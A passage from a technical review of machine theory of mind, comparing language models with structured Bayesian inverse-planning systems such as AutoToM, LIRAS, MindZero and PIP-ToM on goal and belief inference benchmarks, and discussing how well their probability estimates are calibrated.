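|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning alone | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| With the story translated into actions | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| With the program's record as well | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
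| People | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

(The first FANToM figure averages a slightly different set of questions. On that set, the complete system scored 78.5%.)

Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mostly measure how well models read the story and keep track of events, rather than how well they reason about beliefs. The improvement is large, but their distinction between these skills is open to question because the program's record already shows who has seen and heard what. Working this out is a large part of what false-belief tasks are meant to test, and models missed this step with the clear bag. PDDL-Mind may therefore be doing some of the theory-of-mind reasoning for the model.

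The researchers examined 40 of the remaining errors by hand and found that 13 came from a faulty record and 27 from poor reasoning about a correct one. In one story, Karen opened a microwave, saw some chips and left them there. GPT-4o inferred that she was looking for chips, but if she had been, she would presumably have taken them. GPT-4o failed to consider what Karen could have done but didn't, whereas people did consider this when the alien in Baker and colleagues' maze ignored a short cut.

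Inferring goals was also the main difficulty without added structure. On MMToM-QA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 93% of the questions about beliefs but only 52% of those about goals, which is about what guessing would get because each question has two possible answers. With PDDL-Mind's record, the model's score on goals rose to 89%. An accurate list of events is therefore very useful for inferring goals, but the stories involved simple actions like opening cupboards, which are much easier to write rules for than edits to a report.

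Newer models haven't solved these tests by themselves. In *UserHarness*, Qian and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, without added structure, on five established tests. It scored 87% on BigToM, a set of short stories, but only 49% on MMToM-QA, about what it would get by guessing.

The third explanation is that some of the tests are flawed. In the same study, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 6% on ToMi, a set of false-belief stories, while a smaller version scored 55%. When the researchers reworded the prompt so that the models checked each answer for contradictions, the larger version scored 49% and the smaller one 17%. Rewording the prompt shouldn't change which model scores higher if the test measures a stable ability. The low scores probably reflect how the models responded to the prompt more than what they understood about the characters.

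Researchers also disagree about what a test should show. Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that researchers often reach different conclusions because some ask whether a model behaves as people do and others ask whether it produces that behaviour by a similar process. The process matters even to a developer who reasonably cares only about behaviour, because it affects how far good results will carry over to new situations.

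## Combining language models with inverse planning

Inverse planning keeps its predictions and inferences consistent, but someone has to specify the goals, the world and the values of actions in advance. A language model can specify much of this from ordinary text. In most mixed designs, the language model supplies the inputs and a conventional program combines them with Bayes' rule.

### The parts a language model can supply

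A language model can reduce thousands of keystrokes from an editing session to events such as "opened the covering email" and "deleted the plain-language summary". It can also propose hypotheses, which for the report might include a page limit, a non-technical board, a dislike of summaries and a belief that the board already has the summary. Evaluating a short list like this takes much less computation than evaluating every combination of goals and beliefs, but an explanation that the model leaves out gets no probability, however well it fits.

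The language model can also estimate likelihoods, such as how probable it is that someone writing for a non-technical board would delete the summary, so the designer doesn't have to choose a value for each deletion. Finally, it can write the structured model itself by choosing the variables and the rules that connect them.

Systems from 2024 and 2025 divide this work in different ways. Chuanyang Jin and colleagues introduced BIP-ALM with MMToM-QA, the test about a person's actions in a home. Haojun Shi and colleagues introduced LIMP with MuMA-ToM, the test that involves several people. ThoughtTracing, by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, follows several possible accounts of a person's thoughts through a story. It is separate from ThoughtTrace, the collection of users' private notes. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham,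 2025) introduced LAIP, and *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) introduced LIRAS. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated the most parts of the work.

| System | What the language model supplies | What people or ordinary code supply |
|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM | Likelihoods of actions | The variables, the symbols for them and the belief updates |
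| LIMP | Likelihoods, with goals and beliefs written in plain language | A fixed model of two people interacting |
| ThoughtTracing | Hypotheses about a person's thoughts, and their weights | The procedure that carries hypotheses forward |
| LAIP | Hypotheses, possible actions and likelihoods | Bayes' rule |
| LIRAS | The rules of the world, the model of the person and the events | Planning, likelihoods and Bayes' rule |
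| AutoToM | Events, hypotheses, likelihoods and the choice of variables | A menu of variables to choose from, and Bayes' rule |

A model designed by hand for one kind of problem doesn't transfer well. According to Zhang and colleagues, BIP-ALM and LIMP both assume that the person's goal is to find an object and that their beliefs are about where it is. With GPT-4o, LIMP scored 76.6% on MuMA-ToM, the test introduced with it, but only 6.5% on Hi-ToM, which tests reasoning about what one person thinks another person thinks.

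### Leaving the calculation to a program

A language model that can estimate likelihoods could instead be told to work out the posterior directly. Gelpí and colleagues compared the two options using a character who walks between rooms to choose one of three restaurants and can't tell whether a restaurant is open until it comes into view. In one case, the character leaves the Chinese restaurant, gets close enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and goes back for Chinese food. The path suggests a preference for Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP, running on GPT-4o, gave this ranking a probability of 48% among 20 hypotheses, while GPT-4o answering directly gave it 1%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the character still turned back, LAIP gave the same ranking only 0.3%.

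The researchers then tested seven language models on ten such paths. When a program did the arithmetic, the results for all seven models correlated significantly with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Only three models, including GPT-4o, achieved a significant correlation when they did the arithmetic themselves from the same kind of likelihoods. For GPT-4o, it made no difference whether the program or the model did the arithmetic. The program therefore mainly helps weaker models, but it takes so little computation that there is hardly a reason to leave it out.

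LAIP was also better at recognising choices that reveal little about a person's preferences. In one scenario, a character called Alice likes Thai and Indian food, but in three of four scenes she eats something else because she is ill or has few options. LAIP assigned 37% probability to the two hypotheses that matched her real preferences. When the language model answered directly, it assigned them 5% and put 62% on hypotheses about plain or comforting food. This is a single invented case, but an assistant faces the same problem when a user picks the only template their employer allows.

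LIRAS leaves more to conventional code. A language model writes the rules of the world in PDDL, the planning language described earlier, and specifies what the person might want or believe. An extended version of SIPS then works out what a sensible person would do and infers the goal. Ying and colleagues tested what happens without this engine, by having the same language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer from the structured model it had just written. The table shows correlations with people's judgements, including for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025:

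| Judgement | LIRAS | LIRAS without the engine | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of crossing terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Maze: each key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maze: keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Gemini could write a good description of the problem but couldn't solve it. Writing the model automatically gave somewhat worse results than building it by hand. Baker and colleagues' hand-built model of the food trucks had a correlation of 0.91 for desires, although they excluded five scenes that LIRAS had to handle.

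The two maze tests used the same animations with different written rules. In one animation, a figure walks towards a blue key. If each key opens only one door, people think the figure is probably after gem B, because a closer key would have been enough to reach the other gems. If keys are reusable, they think gems A and B are about equally likely. LIRAS changed its answer in the same way. By contrast, o3 rated A and B about equally likely when each key opened only one door. When keys were reusable, o3 and the other language models favoured B.

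LIRAS needs every rule stated, even that people can't walk through buildings. It also reads images one grid square at a time and retries until the code it has written runs. A user editing a report won't supply a list of possible edits and their effects, so this approach currently suits small, well-defined tasks.

### How AutoToM builds a model

AutoToM needs less preparation because it works with plain-language descriptions and never calculates a full plan. One of its test stories is about Noor, a barista making a cappuccino for a customer who wants oat milk. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, but a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk while she is busy. She then makes the drink with the milk in the pitcher. AutoToM must infer whether she believes the pitcher contains oat or almond milk.

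AutoToM proceeds as follows:

1. The language model turns the story into a timeline of situations and actions. The pitcher is empty and Noor fills it with oat milk. Later it contains almond milk and she uses it.
2. The language model chooses the smallest set of variables that seems sufficient to answer the question, starting from the last moment in the timeline.
3. It proposes a few values for each hidden variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them. AutoToM discards values that look very unlikely, and ordinary code combines the rest. Here the result is 0.5 for oat and 0.5 for almond.
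4. AutoToM scores the model. If the score is too low, it tries adding each missing variable and keeps the one that raises the score most. If no variable helps enough, it adds the previous moment in the timeline and tries again.

In Noor's case, AutoToM adds her goal to its model. Noor wants to make an oat-milk cappuccino, so she probably wouldn't use the pitcher if she thought it held almond milk. Her use of the pitcher is therefore evidence that she believes it contains oat milk. This raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9.

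The score, U, is:

U = −H − α|M|

Here H is the entropy of the answer, which measures uncertainty, |M| is the number of mental variables in the model, and α is the penalty for each variable, 0.02. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, H is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). H is 0.693 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.325 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. In a similar example about a florist, the model grew from two mental variables to three. With the same growth, Noor's score would rise from −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733 to −0.325 − 0.06 = −0.385. AutoToM accepts an answer once the score reaches −0.693.

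That threshold is the score for an even split between two answers with no penalty, so it rules out little besides ties. A model with three variables passes once it gives the more likely of two answers a probability of about 0.67.

A more serious problem is that the score is higher for confident answers whether or not they are right. If AutoToM had given 0.9 to almond milk, its score would have been the same. A method that tries several models and picks the most confident one will tend to pick overconfident models, unless the language model's estimates are good enough to prevent it. AutoToM's confidence matched people's fairly well in three classic tasks, but people can be miscalibrated too.

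The only variables available are the person's goal, their belief, what they observed, and what they think about another person's mind. These give 30 possible models for each moment in the timeline. There is no variable for a lasting preference, so a dislike of summaries would have to be treated as a kind of goal.

### AutoToM's results

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions, using GPT-4o to run it. The other models date from late 2024 and early 2025:

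| Test | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM with GPT-4o | Best reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 88.3% | 89.4% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| BigToM | 82.4% | 86.9% | 86.9% (o3-mini) |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0% | 83.0% | 64.7% (o3-mini) |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6% | 81.4% | 82.6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0% | 72.5% | 75.0% (o3-mini) |
| Average | 63.4% | 82.4% | 74.2% (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |

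AutoToM outperformed GPT-4o on every test and had the highest average score. But on every test except MMToM-QA, at least one reasoning model equalled or beat it. Its advantage over reasoning models therefore comes mostly from avoiding low scores and from its very large lead on MMToM-QA.

*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later ran AutoToM's unmodified code on newer models. On MMToM-QA, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 65.0% to 76.5% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 67.2% to 80.2%. The added structure still helped, but by much less than the 39 points it had given GPT-4o. On questions about a small grid where someone is moving coloured blocks, AutoToM lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score from 68.0% to 47.0%. That comparison isn't quite fair to AutoToM, which can't take images and had to work from a written list of positions.

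AutoToM has also helped an assistant in a household simulator, where a program did chores such as setting the table while the assistant watched, inferred its goal and tried to help. The researchers measured the speedup, defined as the number of steps the program needs alone divided by the number it needs with help, minus 1. The speedup was 27.7% with AutoToM, so a task that takes 100 steps alone would take about 78 with help. It was 6.8% with GPT-4o and 6.3% when goals were chosen at random.

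This gap probably overstates the value of the structured model. At each step, AutoToM kept its earlier hypotheses and updated their weights by sequential Monte Carlo, while GPT-4o proposed 20 new goals from only the current situation and action. GPT-4o might have done better if it had been given the program's earlier actions. The test does show that an assistant needs to accumulate evidence, since a single step like walking to the kitchen is consistent with almost every chore.

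### When the likelihoods are wrong

Everything in these systems depends on the likelihoods, and language models don't estimate them in a very principled way. AutoToM gives the language model a goal, a belief and an action, and has it answer A if the action is likely or B if it is unlikely. It then uses the probability of the answer as the likelihood. (CLIPS similarly uses a language model to estimate how likely an instruction is.)

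But true likelihoods add up to 1 across everything the person could have done, and these scores don't have to, which gives vague goals an unfair advantage. Suppose a user could make ten different edits, one of which is deleting the summary. A user who just wants to "improve the report" is equally likely to make any of them, so each has a true likelihood of 0.1. A user with a page limit deletes the summary half the time, so the deletion is five times as likely under the page limit. A language model might reasonably call the deletion likely under both goals, scoring it 0.95 for the vague goal and 0.9 for the page limit, and the evidence would then slightly favour the vague goal. One of AutoToM's prompts makes this worse by including the instruction, "If it's not certain but it's possible, it's likely."

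Small errors in a language model's estimates also multiply over a series of actions. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity*, Zhang and colleagues express the true probability of an action as the language model's estimate plus an error, and each further action introduces another error. The videos in MMToM-QA show about 36 actions on average. If a language model overstated the odds of one goal over another by 10% after each action, 36 actions would turn even odds into odds of about 31 to 1. Errors in random directions would partly cancel, but a language model that misunderstands a goal will probably misjudge many actions in the same direction.

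AutoToM's results are consistent with this. When it used every moment in the MMToM-QA stories instead of only the ones it needed, it used more than five times as much text and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 76.2%, although more evidence should normally help if the likelihoods are correct. In one story, Mark is looking for a salmon. He has opened and closed the stove and four cupboards, and is about to open the microwave. From that last action alone, AutoToM assigned a probability of 0.998 to the hypothesis that he thinks the salmon is in the microwave, so it could ignore the 22 earlier steps.

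Larger language models make slightly better estimates. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity* compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 as the source of likelihoods on MMToM-QA. Accuracy was 65.2% with 8 billion parameters, 66.6% with 70 billion and 69.4% with 405 billion. Even the largest did slightly worse than an older model with 7 billion parameters that the researchers had trained on simulated household activity.

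They found a way to combine the two advantages. They trained only a small model on household activity, then used the change in its predictions to correct a large one:

corrected probability ∝ large model × (small model after training ÷ small model before training)

For example, if training doubles the small model's probability for opening a cupboard, the program doubles the large model's probability too, then rescales the probabilities of all the options to add up to 1. The complete system reached 81.3%. Knowing how people behave in a particular setting seems to matter more than general knowledge, so an assistant for editing reports would probably benefit from records of real edits.

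### Training a model to explain behaviour

AutoToM makes about 27 calls to a language model for each question, which is slow for an assistant that has to update its guess after every action. MindZero does most of the computation during training instead. It trains a small language model to read a person's actions so far and output several possible goals with probabilities in one pass.

The training needs no record of anyone's true goal. Other researchers have trained language models to copy the answers of a Bayesian assistant, but MindZero only needs examples of behaviour and some way to judge how well a goal explains them. For N possible goals m₁ to m_N with stated probabilities q₁ to q_N, the reward is:

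R = Σ qᵢ ln[P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

The first part is high when the model puts most of its probability on goals that are plausible in themselves and make the observed actions likely. The second part is the entropy of the stated probabilities, so it is higher when the model spreads its probability over several goals.

The model gets the highest reward by stating the Bayesian posterior. To see this, write wᵢ for likelihood times prior, P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ), and W for the sum of all the wᵢ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for each goal on the list is pᵢ = wᵢ ÷ W. Replacing wᵢ with W × pᵢ gives:

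R = Σ qᵢ ln(W × pᵢ) − Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ = ln W − Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the stated probabilities are from the posterior. It can't be negative. Since ln x is never more than x − 1, Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ) is at most Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. W doesn't depend on the stated probabilities, so the reward is highest when they match the posterior.

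In the report example with β = 1, w is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the page limit and 0.5 × 0.119 = 0.06 for the board. A model that outputs the correct posterior of 0.81 and 0.19 gets a reward of −1.17. Complete certainty about the page limit gets −1.39, and an even split gets −1.41. Without the entropy term, the model would get the highest reward by putting all its probability on the page limit, the goal with the highest w.

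The model can't give any probability to a goal it leaves out of its list, although it does learn to list goals that cover as much of the probability as possible, because the highest possible reward for a given list is ln W. The goals must also be distinct, because the formula would reward listing the same one twice. The most important limit is that the posterior is only correct for the likelihoods and priors used in training. In a gridworld, a planning program supplied the likelihoods and every goal had the same prior. In the household simulator, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, supplied both, so MindZero would learn any mistake in its estimates of, for example, how people set a table.

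### MindZero's results

In the gridworld, a simulated person wants to put two of eight objects next to each other, and a helper has to work out which two in time to be useful. The household test resembles AutoToM's. These are the speedups, with MindZero trained from models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Gridworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (4B) before training | 1.4% | 2.3% |
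| MindZero (4B) | 23.0% | 19.1% |
| Larger model (8B) before training | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| MindZero (8B) | 24.5% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0% | 17.7% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash failed completely in the gridworld because their guesses kept changing. The helper turned one way and then another, and never picked up an object before the task ended. An assistant that reorganises a report after every edit would have the same problem, even if each guess looked reasonable at the time.

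However, the gridworld comparison gave MindZero an advantage. Its prompt included the fact that the person always picks up the nearer object first, and the other models' prompts did not. The large models also had to answer without extended reasoning to keep up with the task. MindZero was only slightly ahead of Gemini-3-Flash in the household results, which are more convincing.

The researchers then removed parts of the household system one at a time, using the 4-billion-parameter model. Without the prior, which rates how plausible each goal is in advance, the speedup fell from 19.1% to 17.0%. During training, the prior discourages the model from inferring that the person wants every object in the apartment, a goal that makes almost any action look likely. With only one hypothesis at a time, the speedup fell to 10.3%, because the helper committed to a goal too early. Without the entropy term,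 it fell to 5.2%, as the mathematics would suggest, because nothing then stops the model from becoming certain too soon.

Twelve students also did four household tasks in the simulator with different helpers. The average speedup was 2.6% with the untrained small model, 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. The untrained model slowed people down on two of the tasks. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but twelve people are too few to conclude that the two are equally good. The study shows that MindZero can help real people after training on simulated ones, at least when they are told which chore to do.

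MindZero takes little compute to run. On MMToM-QA, a version with 3 billion parameters scored 77.8% and needed about 4 trillion arithmetic operations per question. AutoToM needed 23 trillion with the same small model and scored 51.0%. With Qwen3-235B, it needed 390 trillion and scored 67.5%. Only AutoToM with Gemini-3-Flash did better than MindZero, at 80.2%. Zhang and colleagues considered AutoToM too slow to include in their assistance tests, so there is no direct comparison of the two as helpers.

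MindZero is more efficient than AutoToM but less general. Each version of MindZero learned about one kind of environment, so a developer would have to retrain it with a new source of likelihoods before using it for editing reports. AutoToM can attempt any story without more training. It is also easier to correct, because a person can inspect its variables. In one example, AutoToM wrongly assumed that a chef had seen someone replace the peanut butter in his soup with tomato paste. A user pointed out that this wasn't in the story, and AutoToM recalculated and got the right answer. MindZero shows its hypotheses and their probabilities, but not the steps that led to them.

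### Work from late 2026

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, combined a language model with a conventional program on a physical robot. A person and the robot built a structure from coloured pieces, and each knew only what it should look like from their own side. For each of four possible target views, a small version of GPT-5.4 predicted what the person would do, then compared the predictions with what the person did. The conventional program checked that every move was physically possible.

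People finished in an average of 5.2 steps with this robot and 6.4 steps with one that made no estimate of their goal. The average probability of the correct view rose with each update. But only five people took part, and each task was so short that the robot updated its estimate just twice. The study shows that the design can run on a real robot, but it gives little evidence of how much the inference helps.

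*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) is a more informative study of how systems like AutoToM handle false beliefs. It uses 50 stories in which a character sees an object in one place before someone moves it. Each story has four versions, which vary where the object goes (one of two places) and whether the character sees the move. If the character misses the move, the destination should not affect what they believe.

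All the systems ran on GPT-4o. The table shows how often each was right about where the object was, where the character thought it was, and the character's belief in all four versions of a story:

| System | Real location | Character's belief | All four beliefs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 57.0% | 6% |
| AutoToM | 99% | 57.5% | 18% |
| PIP-ToM | 100% | 98.5% | 96% |

AutoToM has a variable for the character's belief, but it was barely more accurate than GPT-4o alone. Its probabilities come from a language model that is given the whole story, so events the character didn't see can affect the estimate of what the character knows. Liao and colleagues' own system, PIP-ToM, prevents this by keeping a separate record of what each character saw, did, said and heard. Without those records, its accuracy fell to 22% in the versions where the character didn't see the object being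 moved, and all 78 of its wrong answers gave the object's real location.

The large gap isn't surprising, because the researchers designed this test around the problem their system solves, but the weakness is still important for an assistant. In the report example, the assistant may be able to see that nobody attached the summary to the covering email. If this affects its estimate of the user's beliefs, it will conclude that the user also knows the board hasn't seen the summary, and will take the deletion as strong evidence of a page limit.

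PIP-ToM also adjusts AutoToM-style likelihoods. It raises a hypothesis's score when facts the character could have known support it, and lowers the score when they contradict it. For example, if the character has searched a cupboard and found it empty, the score falls for the hypothesis that they think the object is there. If they never opened the cupboard, its contents don't affect the score. On MMToM-QA, GPT-5.4 alone answered 98.0% of questions about beliefs correctly but only 49.7% of those about goals. PIP-ToM raised its score on goals to 91.3%. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 49% on the whole test, so its results depend heavily on how researchers present the material. PIP-ToM scored 90.3% on goals even with GPT-4o, so the added structure made far more difference on these questions than the two years of progress between the models.

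The researchers set the size of each adjustment by rule of thumb instead of estimating a probability from data. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the final scores are not necessarily calibrated, even though they add up to 1 like probabilities. An assistant may do very well using the scores to choose the likeliest goal, but it would need further evidence before treating them as probabilities.

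## Which approach gives better-calibrated estimates

Adding structure often makes a system better at picking the most likely goal, but its probabilities may still be poorly calibrated. Studies that compare structured and unstructured approaches mostly measure accuracy, reward or agreement with people rather than calibration. They give good reason to expect well-calibrated estimates from a structured model if its assumptions are right, but very little evidence about real users.

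### The arguments for and against structure

Collins and colleagues prefer explicit models of the user because an understanding that emerges as a by-product of other training may be brittle. They say people aren't perfectly rational but are predictable enough to be worth modelling. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on SIPS, goes further in the research proposal *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*. Tan aims to build assistants that infer a probability for each possible goal from a user's actions and instructions, using orders of magnitude less data and computation than current approaches. Tan acknowledges that explicit probabilistic models have often been too slow for real-time use. A structured web assistant would also need a formal language for describing websites, which is one of the planned projects.

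The case for a structured model rests on five claims: it keeps competing explanations and gives each a weight, combines evidence by one consistent rule, needs less data, carries over to new situations, and has assumptions that people can inspect.

The opposing argument is that wrong built-in assumptions do harm. A structured model with a mistaken decision rule will keep making the same error however much data it gets, while a network with enough examples can learn habits that no designer thought of. The studies of gambles described earlier partly support both sides, since an unconstrained network did very well but a mixture of classic theories matched it with much less data.

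### Keeping several explanations open

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well assistants learn a user's preferences over five rounds. In each round, the assistant saw three flights with different departure times, durations, prices and numbers of stops. It recommended one, then found out which the user preferred. The users were simulations with fixed preferences. For each feature, a user could strongly or weakly prefer a high or low value, or have no preference, which gave 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

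For comparison, they built a Bayesian assistant that starts by giving all 624 possibilities the same probability. Each time the user chooses a flight, it rules out every set of preferences that would have led to a different choice. It then recommends the flight that best fits the average of the remaining sets. The table shows how often each assistant was right, where guessing would give 33%:

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
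|---|---|---|
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

Most of the language models learned little after the first round. Gemma did no better even with 30 rounds. These are older models, and none had special training in reasoning. The 720 people who played the assistant improved more than most of the models but also ended far below the Bayesian assistant.

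The Bayesian assistant improves because it doesn't commit to one explanation too soon. A user who picks a cheap direct flight may care about the price or about avoiding stops, and a later choice between a cheap flight with stops and an expensive direct one can show which.

Its probabilities would also be calibrated in this task. Suppose that 200 of the 624 sets of preferences still fit after two rounds, and that 150 of them would lead to flight A in the next round. The assistant can then give flight A a probability of 0.75. Because all 624 users are equally common in the test, each of the remaining 200 is equally likely to be the real one, so flight A will be the right answer 75% of the time. Calibration is guaranteed only if the prior matches how common each kind of user is and the choice rule matches how users choose.

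### Combining evidence by one rule

The language models made some mistakes because they didn't use what they had learned. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then had a program choose a flight based on those ratings. This raised Gemma's final accuracy from 37% to 48% and Gemini's from 51% to 57%. Gemma's own recommendation matched the one implied by its ratings only 46% of the time. Even when the researchers gave Gemma the Bayesian assistant's estimates of the user's preferences, its own recommendations were right only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the program chose based on Gemma's ratings.

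This resembles the inconsistency that Muchovej and colleagues found in GPT-4o, and it supports the claim that a single explicit rule helps. But people were also inconsistent, with recommendations that matched their own ratings only 42% of the time.

A language model can also learn to imitate the rule. Qiu and colleagues gave three small models further training on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which the researchers call Bayesian teaching, the examples contained the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table shows accuracy after one round and after five:

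| Model | No further training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian assistant is often wrong, yet it works better as a teacher than one that is always right. This is probably because nobody could infer the correct answer from the evidence available early in a conversation, so training on it rewards the model for guesses it has no basis for. The Bayesian assistant's answers are the best available guesses from the same evidence. Mistakes alone don't help, since Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones.

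Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) then checked whether the trained versions of Gemma were more uncertain about difficult choices, in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. They measured how evenly each version spread its token probabilities over the three flights and compared this with the Bayesian assistant's uncertainty. The correlation was 0.61 for the version trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers and 0.30 for the version trained on correct answers. So Bayesian teaching also made the model's uncertainty a better indicator of which choices were difficult.

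The language models put more probability on their preferred flight than the Bayesian assistant did. This may not be overconfidence, because the assistant's probabilities in this comparison came from applying the Boltzmann rule to each flight's average value, which doesn't give the chance that the user will choose it. Suppose the assistant is certain that the user cares only about price, and three flights have prices of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the study's scale. The user will definitely choose the cheapest, but the rule gives it a probability of just 47% with β at 1, and 80% with β at 4, the value the researchers adopted to make the comparison fairer. The study therefore shows that one model tracks the assistant's uncertainty better than the other, but not whether users choose a flight 80% of the time when either model gives it a probability of 80%.

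### When the users are people

Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 people to state their own preferences and then choose flights. Their choices matched those preferences only 60% of the time. All the trained models and the Bayesian assistant did much worse with these users than with simulated ones, and the models trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers did better than the assistant itself.

The assistant's strict choice rule probably explains much of this, because a single choice that contradicts a set of preferences permanently rules that set out. If each choice had an independent 60% chance of matching a user's stated preferences, those preferences would survive all five rounds only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). The assistant would therefore usually have given them a probability of zero, which is extremely poor calibration. This calculation is a simplification, since some people were much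 more consistent than others.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models handle noisy behaviour better than symbolic models do. Their result is good evidence against this particular assistant, but weak evidence against structured models in general. The strict rule is equivalent to an infinite β, which few designers would choose for real people. Under an ordinary Boltzmann rule, a surprising choice lowers the probability assigned to the user's true preferences, but not to zero.

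The untrained language models did well with human users before seeing any of their choices, apparently because the models' initial predictions already reflected most people's preference for cheap flights. But they didn't improve as they saw more choices. That suggests using a language model for the prior and a program for the updates, which is close to what many mixed designs do.

### How much data each approach needs

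*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a study of human–robot interaction, compared three ways for a robot car to learn about another driver in a simulation. The robot was in the middle of three lanes, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead. Its best plan was to merge in front of a car in the left lane, because that car's driver would slow down to avoid a crash. The driver was a program whose objectives included avoiding collisions, staying in lane and making progress.

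The theory-of-mind learner started with a set of things the driver might care about and learned only how much each one mattered. The black-box learner trained a neural network to predict the driver's movements without assuming any goals. The model-free learner learned by trial and error which of its own actions earned the most reward, without predicting what the driver would do.

When its assumptions were correct, the theory-of-mind learner did well from the start and improved with a little data. The black-box learner usually waited for the other car to pass and merged behind it. Collecting more of its own experience didn't help, because a robot won't see drivers make room if it never tries to merge in front. It caught up only when the researchers added examples from a robot that already knew the best plan, and it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free learner needed several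 orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse.

An editing assistant could get stuck in the same way. If it always assumes that users delete text to meet a page limit, it will never ask whether the board already has the summary, so it will never collect examples of how users respond to that question.

The researchers then changed the driver so that the theory-of-mind learner's assumptions were wrong. One version couldn't see cars in its blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive version tried to stay in front of the robot. The theory-of-mind learner still did better at first in every case. With enough data, the black-box learner caught up in most cases but never overtook it.

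The theory-of-mind learner earned more reward without necessarily making better predictions, so this result supports structure less strongly than it seems to. The learner wrongly expected the aggressive driver to slow down, so it merged in front. This earned more reward in the long run because the robot planned only a few steps ahead, which would otherwise have made it too cautious. A high reward can therefore come from a wrong prediction, which makes reward a poor guide to calibration. Swamy and colleagues also expect black-box learners to do better on average if they get enough data of the right kind, as the opponents of structure argue.

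### Carrying over to new situations

In the same study, the researchers trained both learners on the original driver and tested them with the changed ones. The theory-of-mind learner generally did better, although some changes made the driver slower, which made merging easier. The black-box learner's predictions became unreliable when the other car behaved in ways that weren't in the training data.

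Bayesian teaching shows a different kind of transfer. Qiu and colleagues trained their models only on flights, then tested them on hotels and on real products from an online shop. These are Gemma's results after five rounds:

| Task | No further training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

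The Bayesian assistant scored 81% on hotels, which can be described with four features, as flights can. The shopping task had no Bayesian assistant because the range of things a shopper might want is too large to list. A version of Gemma trained directly on shopping reached 84%, so the skills Gemma learned from flights carried over only partly.

A structured model transfers well to situations its variables can describe, such as a new driver on the same road, but not at all to a task that nobody has described. A language model can attempt almost anything, but we can be less sure that it is still reasoning in the same way. This broader transfer may matter more for editing reports, which is much more like shopping online than booking flights.

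### Inspecting the assumptions

The claim that people can inspect a structured model is the easiest to accept. Anyone reading the Bayesian assistant's choice rule can see that it makes no allowance for the user's mistakes, and a programmer could fix that by changing one formula. Being able to inspect the model makes a bad estimate easier to explain and correct, but it doesn't make the estimates calibrated.

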